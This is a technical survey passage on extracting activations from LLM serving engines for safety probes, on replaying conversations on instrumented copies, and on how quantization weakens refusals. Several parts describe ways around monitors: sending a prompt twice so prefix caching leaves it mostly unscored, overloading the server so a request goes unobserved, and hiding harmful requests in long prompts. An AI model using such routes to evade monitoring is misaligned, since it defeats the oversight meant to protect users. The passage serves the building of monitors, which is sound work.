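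In DMI-Lib, the host records which requests and tokens each batch will contain before the step runs. The GPU copies the activations without labels, and the host matches them to its records once they arrive. This keeps the bookkeeping off the GPU, but it requires the records and the activations to stay in exactly the same order.

### Prefix caching

In the example, the first 32 tokens of B's prompt have no rows because the engine has kept their keys and values and doesn't run the model on them again. This reuse is possible because many prompts begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, and each new turn of a conversation repeats everything before it. The residual vectors, neurons and queries of the reused tokens aren't computed during the new request, so no hook can capture them.

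Prefix caching doesn't affect a probe on the last prompt token, because the engine has to process that token to choose the first token of the answer. A probe that combines scores from the whole prompt can score only the part after the cached text. Someone could exploit this by sending the same prompt twice. If the monitor keeps no scores between requests, it scores the full prompt the first time and only the last few tokens the second time.

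The operator can turn prefix caching off for monitored requests, but then the engine has to process the shared text every time. The operator can instead store the activations alongside the keys and values, as vLLM's built-in extraction feature does (Schmitt-Ulms, *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*). Like a key or a value, a residual vector depends only on its token and the tokens before it, so the engine can reuse it under the same conditions.

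The extra memory depends on how many layers' residual vectors are stored. In Qwen3-8B, the key-value (KV) cache takes up 144 KiB per token in 16-bit numbers. Residual vectors from four layers add 32 KiB, or 22%. Vectors from all 36 layers would add 288 KiB, twice the size of the KV cache, and the server could handle far fewer users at once.

For a probe that processes tokens in order, storing its running score at the end of each cached piece of text would be enough. The score takes up a few bytes and is the same for every request that begins with the same tokens, as long as the operator hasn't changed the probe.

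Caching also makes it harder to apply different tools to different users. If the engine steers one request, the cached keys and values reflect the steering, so an unsteered request with the same opening text must not reuse them. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different tools for requests that share a cached prefix.

### Models split over several GPUs

With tensor parallelism, each GPU has a complete copy of the residual stream after the all-reduce, so a tool can usually read it from any one of them. The fused all-reduce described earlier is an exception. vLLM-Lens, a plug-in for research on very large open models, captures the residual stream only on the first GPU.

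Inside a block, each GPU has only its own attention heads and neurons. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) ran a model with 35 billion parameters on two H100s and used a vLLM Hook worker to save queries and keys. Each GPU saved those of its own heads, and the researchers joined the two files afterwards.

DMI-Lib works the same way, with a separate buffer and background thread for each GPU. It labels every record with the GPU it came from, so the GPUs don't have to exchange anything during the run. On Qwen3-14B, this added 1.7–3.3% to the running time.

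A linear probe doesn't need the joined vector. If GPU $g$ holds the neurons $n_g$ and the matching probe weights $w_g$, then

$$w \cdot n = \sum_g w_g \cdot n_g ,$$

so each GPU can compute its own part and pass on a single number per token. A probe with a nonlinear first layer, or a sparse autoencoder, has to add up the parts for each of its units before it applies the nonlinear function.

Very large models may also use pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different GPUs. A probe on one layer then runs on the GPU holding that layer. vLLM-Lens supports both kinds of splitting. Its developers used it to run three lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, across 16 H100s. Evaluating 371 texts took less than four and a half minutes.

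### How much data the activations contain

Schmitt-Ulms gives an example for Qwen3-8B, whose residual vector has 4,096 entries. Reading four layers over a text of 8,192 tokens in 16-bit numbers produces

$$4 \times 4{,}096 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 256 \text{ MiB}.$$

A model's internal activations take up too much space to send back with the text of an answer, and larger models produce more of them. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) calculate that the residual vectors from all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 1.97 gigabytes for 1,500 tokens. Saving the attention and MLP outputs too brings the total to 5.9 gigabytes.

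The main bottleneck is the PCIe connection between the GPU and the host. On an H100 it carries at most about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, roughly a fiftieth of the speed of the GPU's own memory. The 256 MiB in the example take at least 4 milliseconds to transfer. The transfer may not delay the model, because the GPU can compute while it sends data, but on average the connection has to send the data as fast as the GPU produces it.

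Whether the PCIe connection can keep up depends on how much data the tool reads. In ProjectDMX's comparison on Qwen3-4B, the 37 tensors from vLLM's extraction feature come to about 190 kilobytes per token. DMI saved about 13 times as much, or roughly 2.5 megabytes per token. At that size, the connection can carry the activations of about 26,000 tokens per second. An H100 at half its peak arithmetic speed could process around 60,000 prompt tokens per second with this model, so a full capture would fall behind on long prompts. During generation, the engine produces far fewer tokens per second, so the connection is much less likely to limit it.

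Yu and colleagues tested such an overload by processing only prompts. A small set of hooks slowed the run by 13–32%. With all 325 hooks, including those that read attention patterns from the slow attention implementation, the run took about seven to eight times as long. A larger buffer delayed the overload but did not prevent it.

When the buffer fills up, DMI-Lib lets the operator choose whether to pause the model or drop data. In one test, dropping the activations of some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% without changing the model's answers. Losing random requests may not matter for a research dataset, but it is unacceptable for a safety monitor, because an attacker could try to overload the server so that their own request goes unobserved.

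### Running the probe on the GPU

Most monitors need only a score, so exporting the whole activation is wasteful. A linear probe on a 4,096-entry residual vector reduces 8 KiB of activations to a 4-byte score. This takes about 8,000 operations per token, compared with about 16 billion to run an eight-billion-parameter model.

Even a probe that reads every layer doesn't have to store every layer. If $h_{l,t}$ is the residual vector at layer $l$ for token $t$, and $w_l$ holds the probe's weights for that layer, then the score is

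$$s_t = b + \sum_l w_l \cdot h_{l,t} .$$

The GPU can add each layer's contribution to a running total and discard the vector. To smooth out isolated spikes, a monitor can also average the scores over time with

$$\bar s_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\bar s_{t-1} ,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. This requires only one stored number per request between tokens.

More elaborate probes can be almost as efficient. Kramár and colleagues use probes that compute an attention-weighted average of scores over the text, with a fixed query vector. They show that such a probe can update its result with each new token by keeping running sums, much as FlashAttention does, without a cache of its own. The work therefore grows linearly with the length of the text rather than quadratically.

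Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need much more compute and memory. Suppose an SAE has 32 times as many features as the residual vector has entries. For a vector of width 4,096, its encoder has 537 million weights, takes up about 1.1 gigabytes in 16 bits, and needs about 7% as many operations per token as the eight-billion-parameter model. This is in line with measurements by Blum and colleagues on four models, where an SAE on one layer increased the average time between tokens by 2.6–9.1% and SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5–42.8%.

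Part of the lost throughput comes from the memory the SAEs take up. In a test with Llama-3.1-70B on four GPUs, they occupied 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, which the engine could otherwise have used for the KV cache. When Blum and colleagues switched the SAEs off but left them in memory, the server completed 12% more requests. Freeing that memory for the cache added another 20%, because the server could handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

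The alternative is to run the probe on the host, as Undercurrent does. The operator can then write it in ordinary Python and change it without touching the GPU program. Khatri timed this only for GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where a small neural-network probe took 0.16 milliseconds per activation. Eight probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, under 3% of the 47 milliseconds the model itself took. Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 took only 7 milliseconds per token in tests by Yu and colleagues, so the same eight probes would add 18% for one user. If the host ran them one after another for 32 users, they would add 41 milliseconds to every step.

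Undercurrent can also run probes in the background so that they don't delay the answer. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation. When the tool could drop data, generation continued at full speed, but the probe missed about half of the activations. When it had to process everything, throughput fell by 53%.

A monitor meant to stop an answer also has to account for the engine's schedule. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so according to Khatri the model generates at least one more token after the probe raises an alarm. Making the engine wait for a slow probe would delay every request in the batch.

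Exporting activations lets a team apply a new probe to old traffic without running the texts again, which it couldn't do if it had saved only the scores. A reasonable compromise is to compute scores for all requests on the GPU and export activations only for flagged requests or selected tokens. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the repository page for an earlier version of vLLM Hook, notes that when the tool saves activations only for the last prompt token, the delay doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

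### Six tools for serving engines

vLLM's own feature grew out of speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some draft models take residual vectors from the large model as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass these vectors along. The extraction feature uses a dummy draft model that makes no predictions and simply stores the vectors in its own part of the KV cache. Another component then writes them to a file.

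Schmitt-Ulms described a first version that saved hidden states only for prompt tokens and made the engine wait while it wrote the file. The version described in vLLM's current documentation page, *Hidden State Extraction*, can also save them for the answer's tokens, and it writes the file in the background. But the operator has to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts over several steps so that other users don't have to wait for them. The feature also occupies the setting for speculative decoding, so an operator probably can't use it on a server that relies on a real draft model for speed. It suits people who collect training data or analyse activations offline better than those who need real-time alerts.

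The table compares it with the other tools. All except Undercurrent and vLLM-Lens are designed to work with CUDA graphs or with an engine path that should preserve them.

| Tool | What it reads | Keeps CUDA graphs? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's extraction feature | Residual stream at chosen layers | Probably, as it uses the engine's own path | No overhead figure; uses KV-cache memory |
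| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Probably not, as it uses PyTorch hooks | About 20% slower than plain vLLM |
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Residual stream, queries and keys | Yes, by default | "Small", without a figure |
| DMI-Lib | Nearly everything except the attention pattern | Yes | 0.4–6.8% offline, about 6% online |
| OrigaMI | Eight kinds of location, including attention weights | Yes | 1.84% on average; much more for SAEs |
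| Undercurrent | Residual stream, block outputs, final normalised vector | No | Not measured on a GPU |

OrigaMI gets the attention weights from its modified kernel, FlashInspect. Yu and colleagues measured an older version of vLLM Hook and found that it severely delayed the first token. Ko and colleagues have since rebuilt vLLM Hook to copy activations into fixed buffers inside the CUDA graph. They describe the remaining overhead as small, which is plausible because DMI-Lib and OrigaMI use the same approach, but the claim needs a published measurement.

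The percentages can't be used to rank the tools, because each team tested its own tool under different conditions. DMI-Lib's offline figures come from runs with Hugging Face's library on an H100, and only its online figure comes from vLLM. The offline figures are for the heavier of two settings, in which the tool copied seven activations per layer to the host and slowed the run by 3.6% on average.

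OrigaMI's 1.84% is an average over nine interpretability methods and four models on A100 GPUs. Most of these methods steer the model, so they export nothing, and the ones that read internals usually return a few bytes per request. The test also kept the server fully loaded. Each step takes longer with a full batch, so any fixed overhead per step is a smaller share of the total than on a lightly loaded server. When Blum and colleagues ran six methods at once, throughput fell by 9.7%.

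The vLLM-Lens figure comes from reading one layer of OPT-30B, an older model, for every token of 1,000 answers. Losing 20% would be a lot for a commercial service but would hardly matter for a research project. In the same test, the tool was eight times as fast as Hugging Face's library with hooks.

### Why research libraries look so slow

Blum and colleagues also compared OrigaMI with two popular research libraries, NNsight and TransformerLens. They used each of the three to add a steering vector to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the average time between tokens relative to vLLM without steering.

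| Tool | Added time between tokens |
|---|---|
| OrigaMI | 1.2% |
| NNsight | 154% |
| TransformerLens | 443% |

The results for a probe were similar. Adding one vector takes almost no arithmetic, so the large numbers come from the software around it. Both libraries run the model eagerly, with Python launching each kernel. TransformerLens also has its own implementation of the model, so the 443% includes the speed gap between that implementation and vLLM when no hooks are attached.

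The comparison therefore shows what an operator would lose by serving users from a research library, not that reading activations is inherently slow. It may also be out of date for NNsight. vLLM-Lens's developers found NNsight's vLLM version about 11 times slower than their own tool, but in a preliminary test an improved version matched their tool's speed on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four.

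### Probes at Google and Anthropic

Two AI companies have published results from probes on real traffic. One is Google, whose cyberattack probes in Gemini were mentioned earlier. The probes that Kramár and colleagues describe in detail read every token of the user's input.

Reading every token matters because an attacker can hide a harmful request in a very long prompt. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of such attacks. The probe the team selected, which uses the highest average score in any ten-token window, missed 3%. Such a monitor needs the activations of the complete prompt, so prefix caching affects it much more than it affects a probe on the last token.

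Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases, and Flash handles the uncertain ones, which are fewer than one in ten. In their tests, the combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, although the error bars were wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar system, built to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

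The team tested this in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, running the system on production traffic without affecting what users saw. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

In the team's experiments on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks got past a probe that read all layers, and a larger share got past probes that read fewer. The running total over layers is therefore especially useful, because exporting every layer for every user would produce an enormous amount of data.

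Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. They assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096, but the model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The corrected figure is about 667,000 operations, still far less than the classifier needs. Almost all the computation in the combined system comes from the second classifier.

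They put the total at 3.5% of the computation their previous classifier system used, not of the computation used to run Claude. An earlier published version of that system added about 23% to the computation of running the model. If the previous system added a similar amount, the new one adds less than 1%. Like Google's figures, these measure computation, so they wouldn't show a delay caused by getting the activations out of the serving engine.

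## Can a full-precision copy stand in for the deployed model?

An operator who can't read an internal value while the model serves live traffic can rerun the same text later on an instrumented copy. A full-precision copy is usually close enough to the deployed model for statistics over many conversations. It is less reliable for explaining a single answer, and it can't show whether the quantized model still refuses harmful requests.

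### Replaying a logged conversation

For a replay, the serving engine logs the token IDs of each prompt and answer. The operator later runs the whole sequence through a copy of the model in eager execution, with hooks wherever a tool needs them. Because the log already contains the answer, the copy can compute the activations at every position in one forward pass, without generating anything. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use such passes in *DiFR* to check whether a provider ran the model it advertised. They report that the passes have three to five times the throughput of generation.

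A token ID takes up four bytes, whereas the residual vectors from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 32 KiB per token, about 8,000 times as much. The operator can therefore log every token ID and decide later what to read. The log should contain token IDs, not just text, because retokenising the text can split it differently. It should also record any steering, because the copy has to apply it at the same tokens.

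The operator can reduce the computation spent on second forward passes by replaying only some conversations. Replaying 1% of them adds about 1% to the arithmetic but leaves the other 99% unexamined. A replay can't stop a response unless the operator holds back every answer until its replay has finished. The operator also has to keep users' text for replay, whereas with a live probe it can keep only the score. Khatri points out that activations and probe scores also derive from what users wrote, and recommends that operators disclose what they monitor and keep that data only as long as they need it.

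Because the log fixes the tokens, the copy processes exactly the same text as the deployed model did. That doesn't guarantee the same activations. Nor does it prove that the model wrote the answer, since a forward pass would work just as well on an answer that a person had typed in. To check the generation itself, the operator also has to log the sampler's random seed. vLLM derives a random number $g_i$ for each vocabulary entry from the seed and picks the token with the highest value of

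$$\ell_i + T g_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the token's logit and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. With the same seed, the copy can repeat this choice at every position. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, it picked the logged token more than 98% of the time.

### Why the same weights give different numbers

In floating-point arithmetic, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Kernels usually keep running sums in 32 bits, which makes the error much smaller, but the results can still differ after the final rounding to 16 bits.

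A GPU adds numbers in the same order each time it repeats the same operation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gets identical bits every time. The order changes when the engine picks a different kernel or splits a sum into a different number of parts. Both choices depend on how many tokens are in the batch, so the values computed for a user's request depend on how busy the server is.

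The effect is visible in the output. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Detent* that changing only the load in SGLang altered the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

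A replay can't branch off like this, because the log supplies each next token. But processing the whole text in a single pass, which saves compute, also changes the numbers. Suppose the server processed a prompt of 100 tokens at once and then generated 50 more one by one. The replay processes all 150 together, so the attention kernel groups the keys differently and adds up their contributions in a different order. Xin and colleagues found that when a training program recomputed text from a serving engine, only 1.0% to 47.7% of the tokens matched bit for bit.

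Most of the mismatches are small. If the engine gave token $y_t$ the probability $q(y_t)$ and the copy gives it $p(y_t)$, a simple measure over $N$ tokens is

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big[\log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t)\big].$$

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured $d = 0.0008$ between vLLM and a training program, both running a seven-billion-parameter model in BF16. For small differences, $d$ is about half the mean squared difference in log probability, so a typical token's probability differed by roughly 4%. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports a mismatch about 24 times smaller in FP16, which stores three more bits of precision than BF16. Operators benefit from the smaller mismatch only if they deploy the model in FP16.

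The differences also follow a pattern, so averaging over many conversations won't necessarily remove them. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies the engine, the attention software and the GPU type from prompts and answers alone, when the model always picks the most likely token. The differences are probably too small to matter for most probes, since switching GPU types barely changed the false-positive rate in the test described earlier.

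### Mixture-of-experts models choose different experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can have a large effect. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place in the router's selection, a rounding error can decide which one runs.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, then ran the same tokens through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers picked a different set of experts in Megatron. Each token passes through 48 routers, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. A researcher who studied an expert's neurons in such a replay could be looking at neurons that didn't run for that token in the original.

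The remedy is to log the experts as well. If $I_i$ is 1 for each expert that the engine used and 0 for the others, the copy computes its own router logits $s_i$ but weights the experts' outputs by

$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{s_j}} ,$$

so only the original experts contribute. In the test by Ma and colleagues, this halved the mismatch in token probabilities, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. The model uses eight of 128 experts in each layer, so the log needs 384 bytes per token. Some training systems already record this information. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes one that stores token IDs, log probabilities and chosen experts for whole multi-turn conversations.

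Without a log of which experts the deployed model used, the choice of software can matter as much as some forms of quantization. Karvonen and colleagues found that running Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hugging Face's library instead of vLLM changed its outputs about as much as quantizing the KV cache to FP8 within vLLM.

### Making the two runs match exactly

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, Thinking Machines Lab's best version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

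Reproducible output slows the server for everyone using it. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for reproducible output forced its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. According to Xin and colleagues, the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang multiply the time per output token by 1.67 to 10.3.

The Detent system takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and numerical results change mainly because the engine switches between kernels. Detent finds the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel runs and fixes them before the server starts. With Detent on four GPUs, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B reproduced their seeded outputs bit for bit in different batches and with different splits between prompt and generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels built to make training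 and inference match bit for bit, with little overhead.

An exact replay has to use the deployed engine's kernels and settings, so the operator can't run it in a more convenient research library. FlashAttention, for example, still doesn't write out the attention pattern. But no users are waiting on the copy, so a tool can take the time to save the exact queries and keys and rebuild the pattern from them. Xin and colleagues tested BF16 models, so their results don't show that a quantized deployment can be replayed exactly.

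### Quantization changes more than kernel noise does

Khatri's release test used tiny models with random weights in FP32, and Hugging Face's library and vLLM agreed to within one part in a thousand. In BF16, a single rounding can change a number by 0.4%, four times that tolerance, so two correct engines could fail the same test. Random weights probably also lack the outlier channels that make real activations hard to round accurately. Both engines ran unquantized weights, so the test doesn't measure how far a quantized model departs from the original.

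Karvonen and colleagues compared the deployed model's activations with the copy's by multiplying each activation $a$ by a random matrix $P$ to get a short fingerprint $f = Pa$, often only eight numbers long. The deployed engine logs its fingerprint, the copy computes its own, and the distance between the two shows how much the activations differ. Two tokens were enough to tell a 4-bit model from the full-precision one with an AUC above 0.999. Quantizing only the KV cache to FP8 took about four tokens to detect on Llama-3.1-8B and up to 20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's activations differed little between an Apple and an Nvidia chip but much more after 4-bit AWQ quantization.

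A difference that is easy to detect may still be harmless. *DECK* tests replay directly by running the same 1,000 questions and answers through Llama-3-8B-Instruct in NF4 and again in FP16. Probes for correct answers, trained separately on each set of last-layer activations, led to the same findings. Together with the good results for frozen probes, this suggests that a full-precision replay is adequate for many questions about what a model represents on average.

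Some quantized models differ much more from the original. In experiments by Yu, Wang and colleagues, training could tolerate more than 200 times the mismatch of an ordinary BF16 engine, but a seven-billion-parameter model with FP8 in every layer exceeded that limit and rarely answered correctly. Of the quantized versions they tried, only those that kept the first layer's KV cache in BF16 stayed within the limit. An operator can screen for these models by logging the deployed model's token probabilities and computing $d$ against the full-precision copy. Yu, Wang and colleagues checked six configurations this way in 24 minutes on one GPU.

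### Running the quantized weights in ordinary arithmetic

A copy that unpacks the quantized weights to 16 bits and multiplies them in eager execution is a closer substitute. With weight-only quantization, the serving engine also multiplies in 16 bits, so the copy and the deployed model should differ only in small numerical errors from their kernels and, in mixture-of-experts models, any changes in which experts the router selects.

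If the engine also rounds activations, the copy misses part of the effect of quantization. Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, compared the real kernel for MXFP8, the 8-bit counterpart of MXFP4, with 16-bit multiplication one layer at a time. The outputs differed by about 2.7% in an ordinary layer and 4.9% in an expert, which Zhang attributes to the rounding of activations. The copy can simulate that rounding, but it has to use the same scales as the engine.

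The copy also has to use the deployed codes instead of quantizing the original weights again. Zhang cites a case in which two programs independently quantized the same weights to FP8 and produced weights that differed by 3.8% on average.

Even identical 8-bit weights don't guarantee a close match. Zhang compared a training program running in MXFP8 with a serving engine. Switching the engine from BF16 to MXFP8, with the same 8-bit weights as the training program, reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by only 16%. Two BF16 programs agreed 2.5 to 10 times more closely. Each MXFP8 program rounds activations with its own kernels, which probably explains much of the remaining mismatch. The experiments were short and used one random seed per configuration, but they suggest that a quantized copy matches an 8-bit deployment only slightly better than a BF16 copy does, unless it also runs the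 same kernels. *FP8-RL* (2026) found a larger benefit from matching the formats, but over long training runs in which the mismatch built up.

### Does a safety audit of the original cover the quantized model?

Companies often test a model's safety at full precision and then check only that the quantized version still gives good answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and number format. The combinations covered six models of up to seven billion parameters, 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, and seven levels of GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers.

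In nine combinations, quality stayed stable or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. The table lists these combinations and shows the changes in points. BERTScore measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
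| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The most dramatic rows are the least typical of the problem. A rise of eight points in BERTScore means the answers changed a great deal, and a team checking for changes in either direction would have noticed. In five cases, BERTScore moved by less than two points either way, but the losses were 12 to 23 points, which is still far too much for a safety team to miss.

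The quantization method seems to matter as well as the number of bits. The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions but none of the six made with a common 4-bit GGUF setting. When a language model judged the refusals, the GGUF setting changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, compared with 57 for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. The study doesn't establish why. NF4 caused no such loss in the Qwen3 models tested in *Silent Alarm*.

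Inspecting the internals would not have revealed the problem. Kadadekar compared the refusal direction, a direction in activation space associated with refusing, before and after AWQ and GPTQ quantization. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every case, even when refusals collapsed. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much quantization error as others, but this was true in both safe and dangerous versions. A model can apparently keep recognising harmful requests while the link between recognition and refusal weakens, which would also explain how frozen probes can keep working on it.

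A change in the wording of refusals was a better warning sign. A score based on the opening and length of refusals flagged all nine cases and one near miss, while clearing 23 of the 45 quantized versions. But Kadadekar fitted the score to these same versions, so it may do worse on others.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* covers five models of seven to eight billion parameters. With 8-bit GPTQ, none lost more than 1.9% of its score on any of three multiple-choice medical tests. At 4 bits, refusals of harmful medical requests fell in Qwen2.5-7B, as mentioned earlier, and fell by 28.3% in Meditron-7B. Meditron had refused only about 46 of 450 requests before quantization, so this amounts to 13 fewer refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's reported score on emergency cases fell by 26.8% at 4 bits, but that figure comes from 19 conversations, and each model graded its own answers, so quantization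 may have changed the grading too.

These studies cover small models, and larger ones may lose less when quantized. Still, they show that even if a model passes a safety test at full precision, its 4-bit version may not. Someone can also deliberately prepare a checkpoint that behaves differently once it is quantized.

### Choosing a substitute

| | Full-precision copy | Quantized weights without fused kernels | Deployed engine with instrumentation |
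|---|---|---|---|
| Values a tool can read | All | All | Those in memory, and others it can recompute |
| Gradients | Yes | Yes, but only approximate if the copy rounds activations | Generally no |
| Includes the effect of rounded weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Includes the effect of rounded activations and cache | No | Only if simulated | Yes |
| Same numbers as those behind the answer | No | Approximately | Yes, if it runs live and the hooks don't change the rounding |
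| Can stop or steer the answer | No | No | Yes |

The full-precision copy suits exploratory work, especially with sparse autoencoders, since many of their features may not survive 4-bit rounding. A finding from the copy is a hypothesis about the deployed model. The operator can test whether it still holds after rounding by using the quantized weights, then check the few most important values in the deployed engine.

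Fingerprints can link a replay to the original run. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, logging them for only some tokens took less than half a byte per token on average when both runs used the same type of GPU. The operator first measures how much the fingerprints normally differ between the engine and the copy. If the difference for a particular conversation is well outside that range, its replay isn't a sound basis for explaining the answer.

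Refusal tests need no access to internals. The operator can send the test prompts to the production server, which runs the deployed weights, kernels and cache format, and read the answers.
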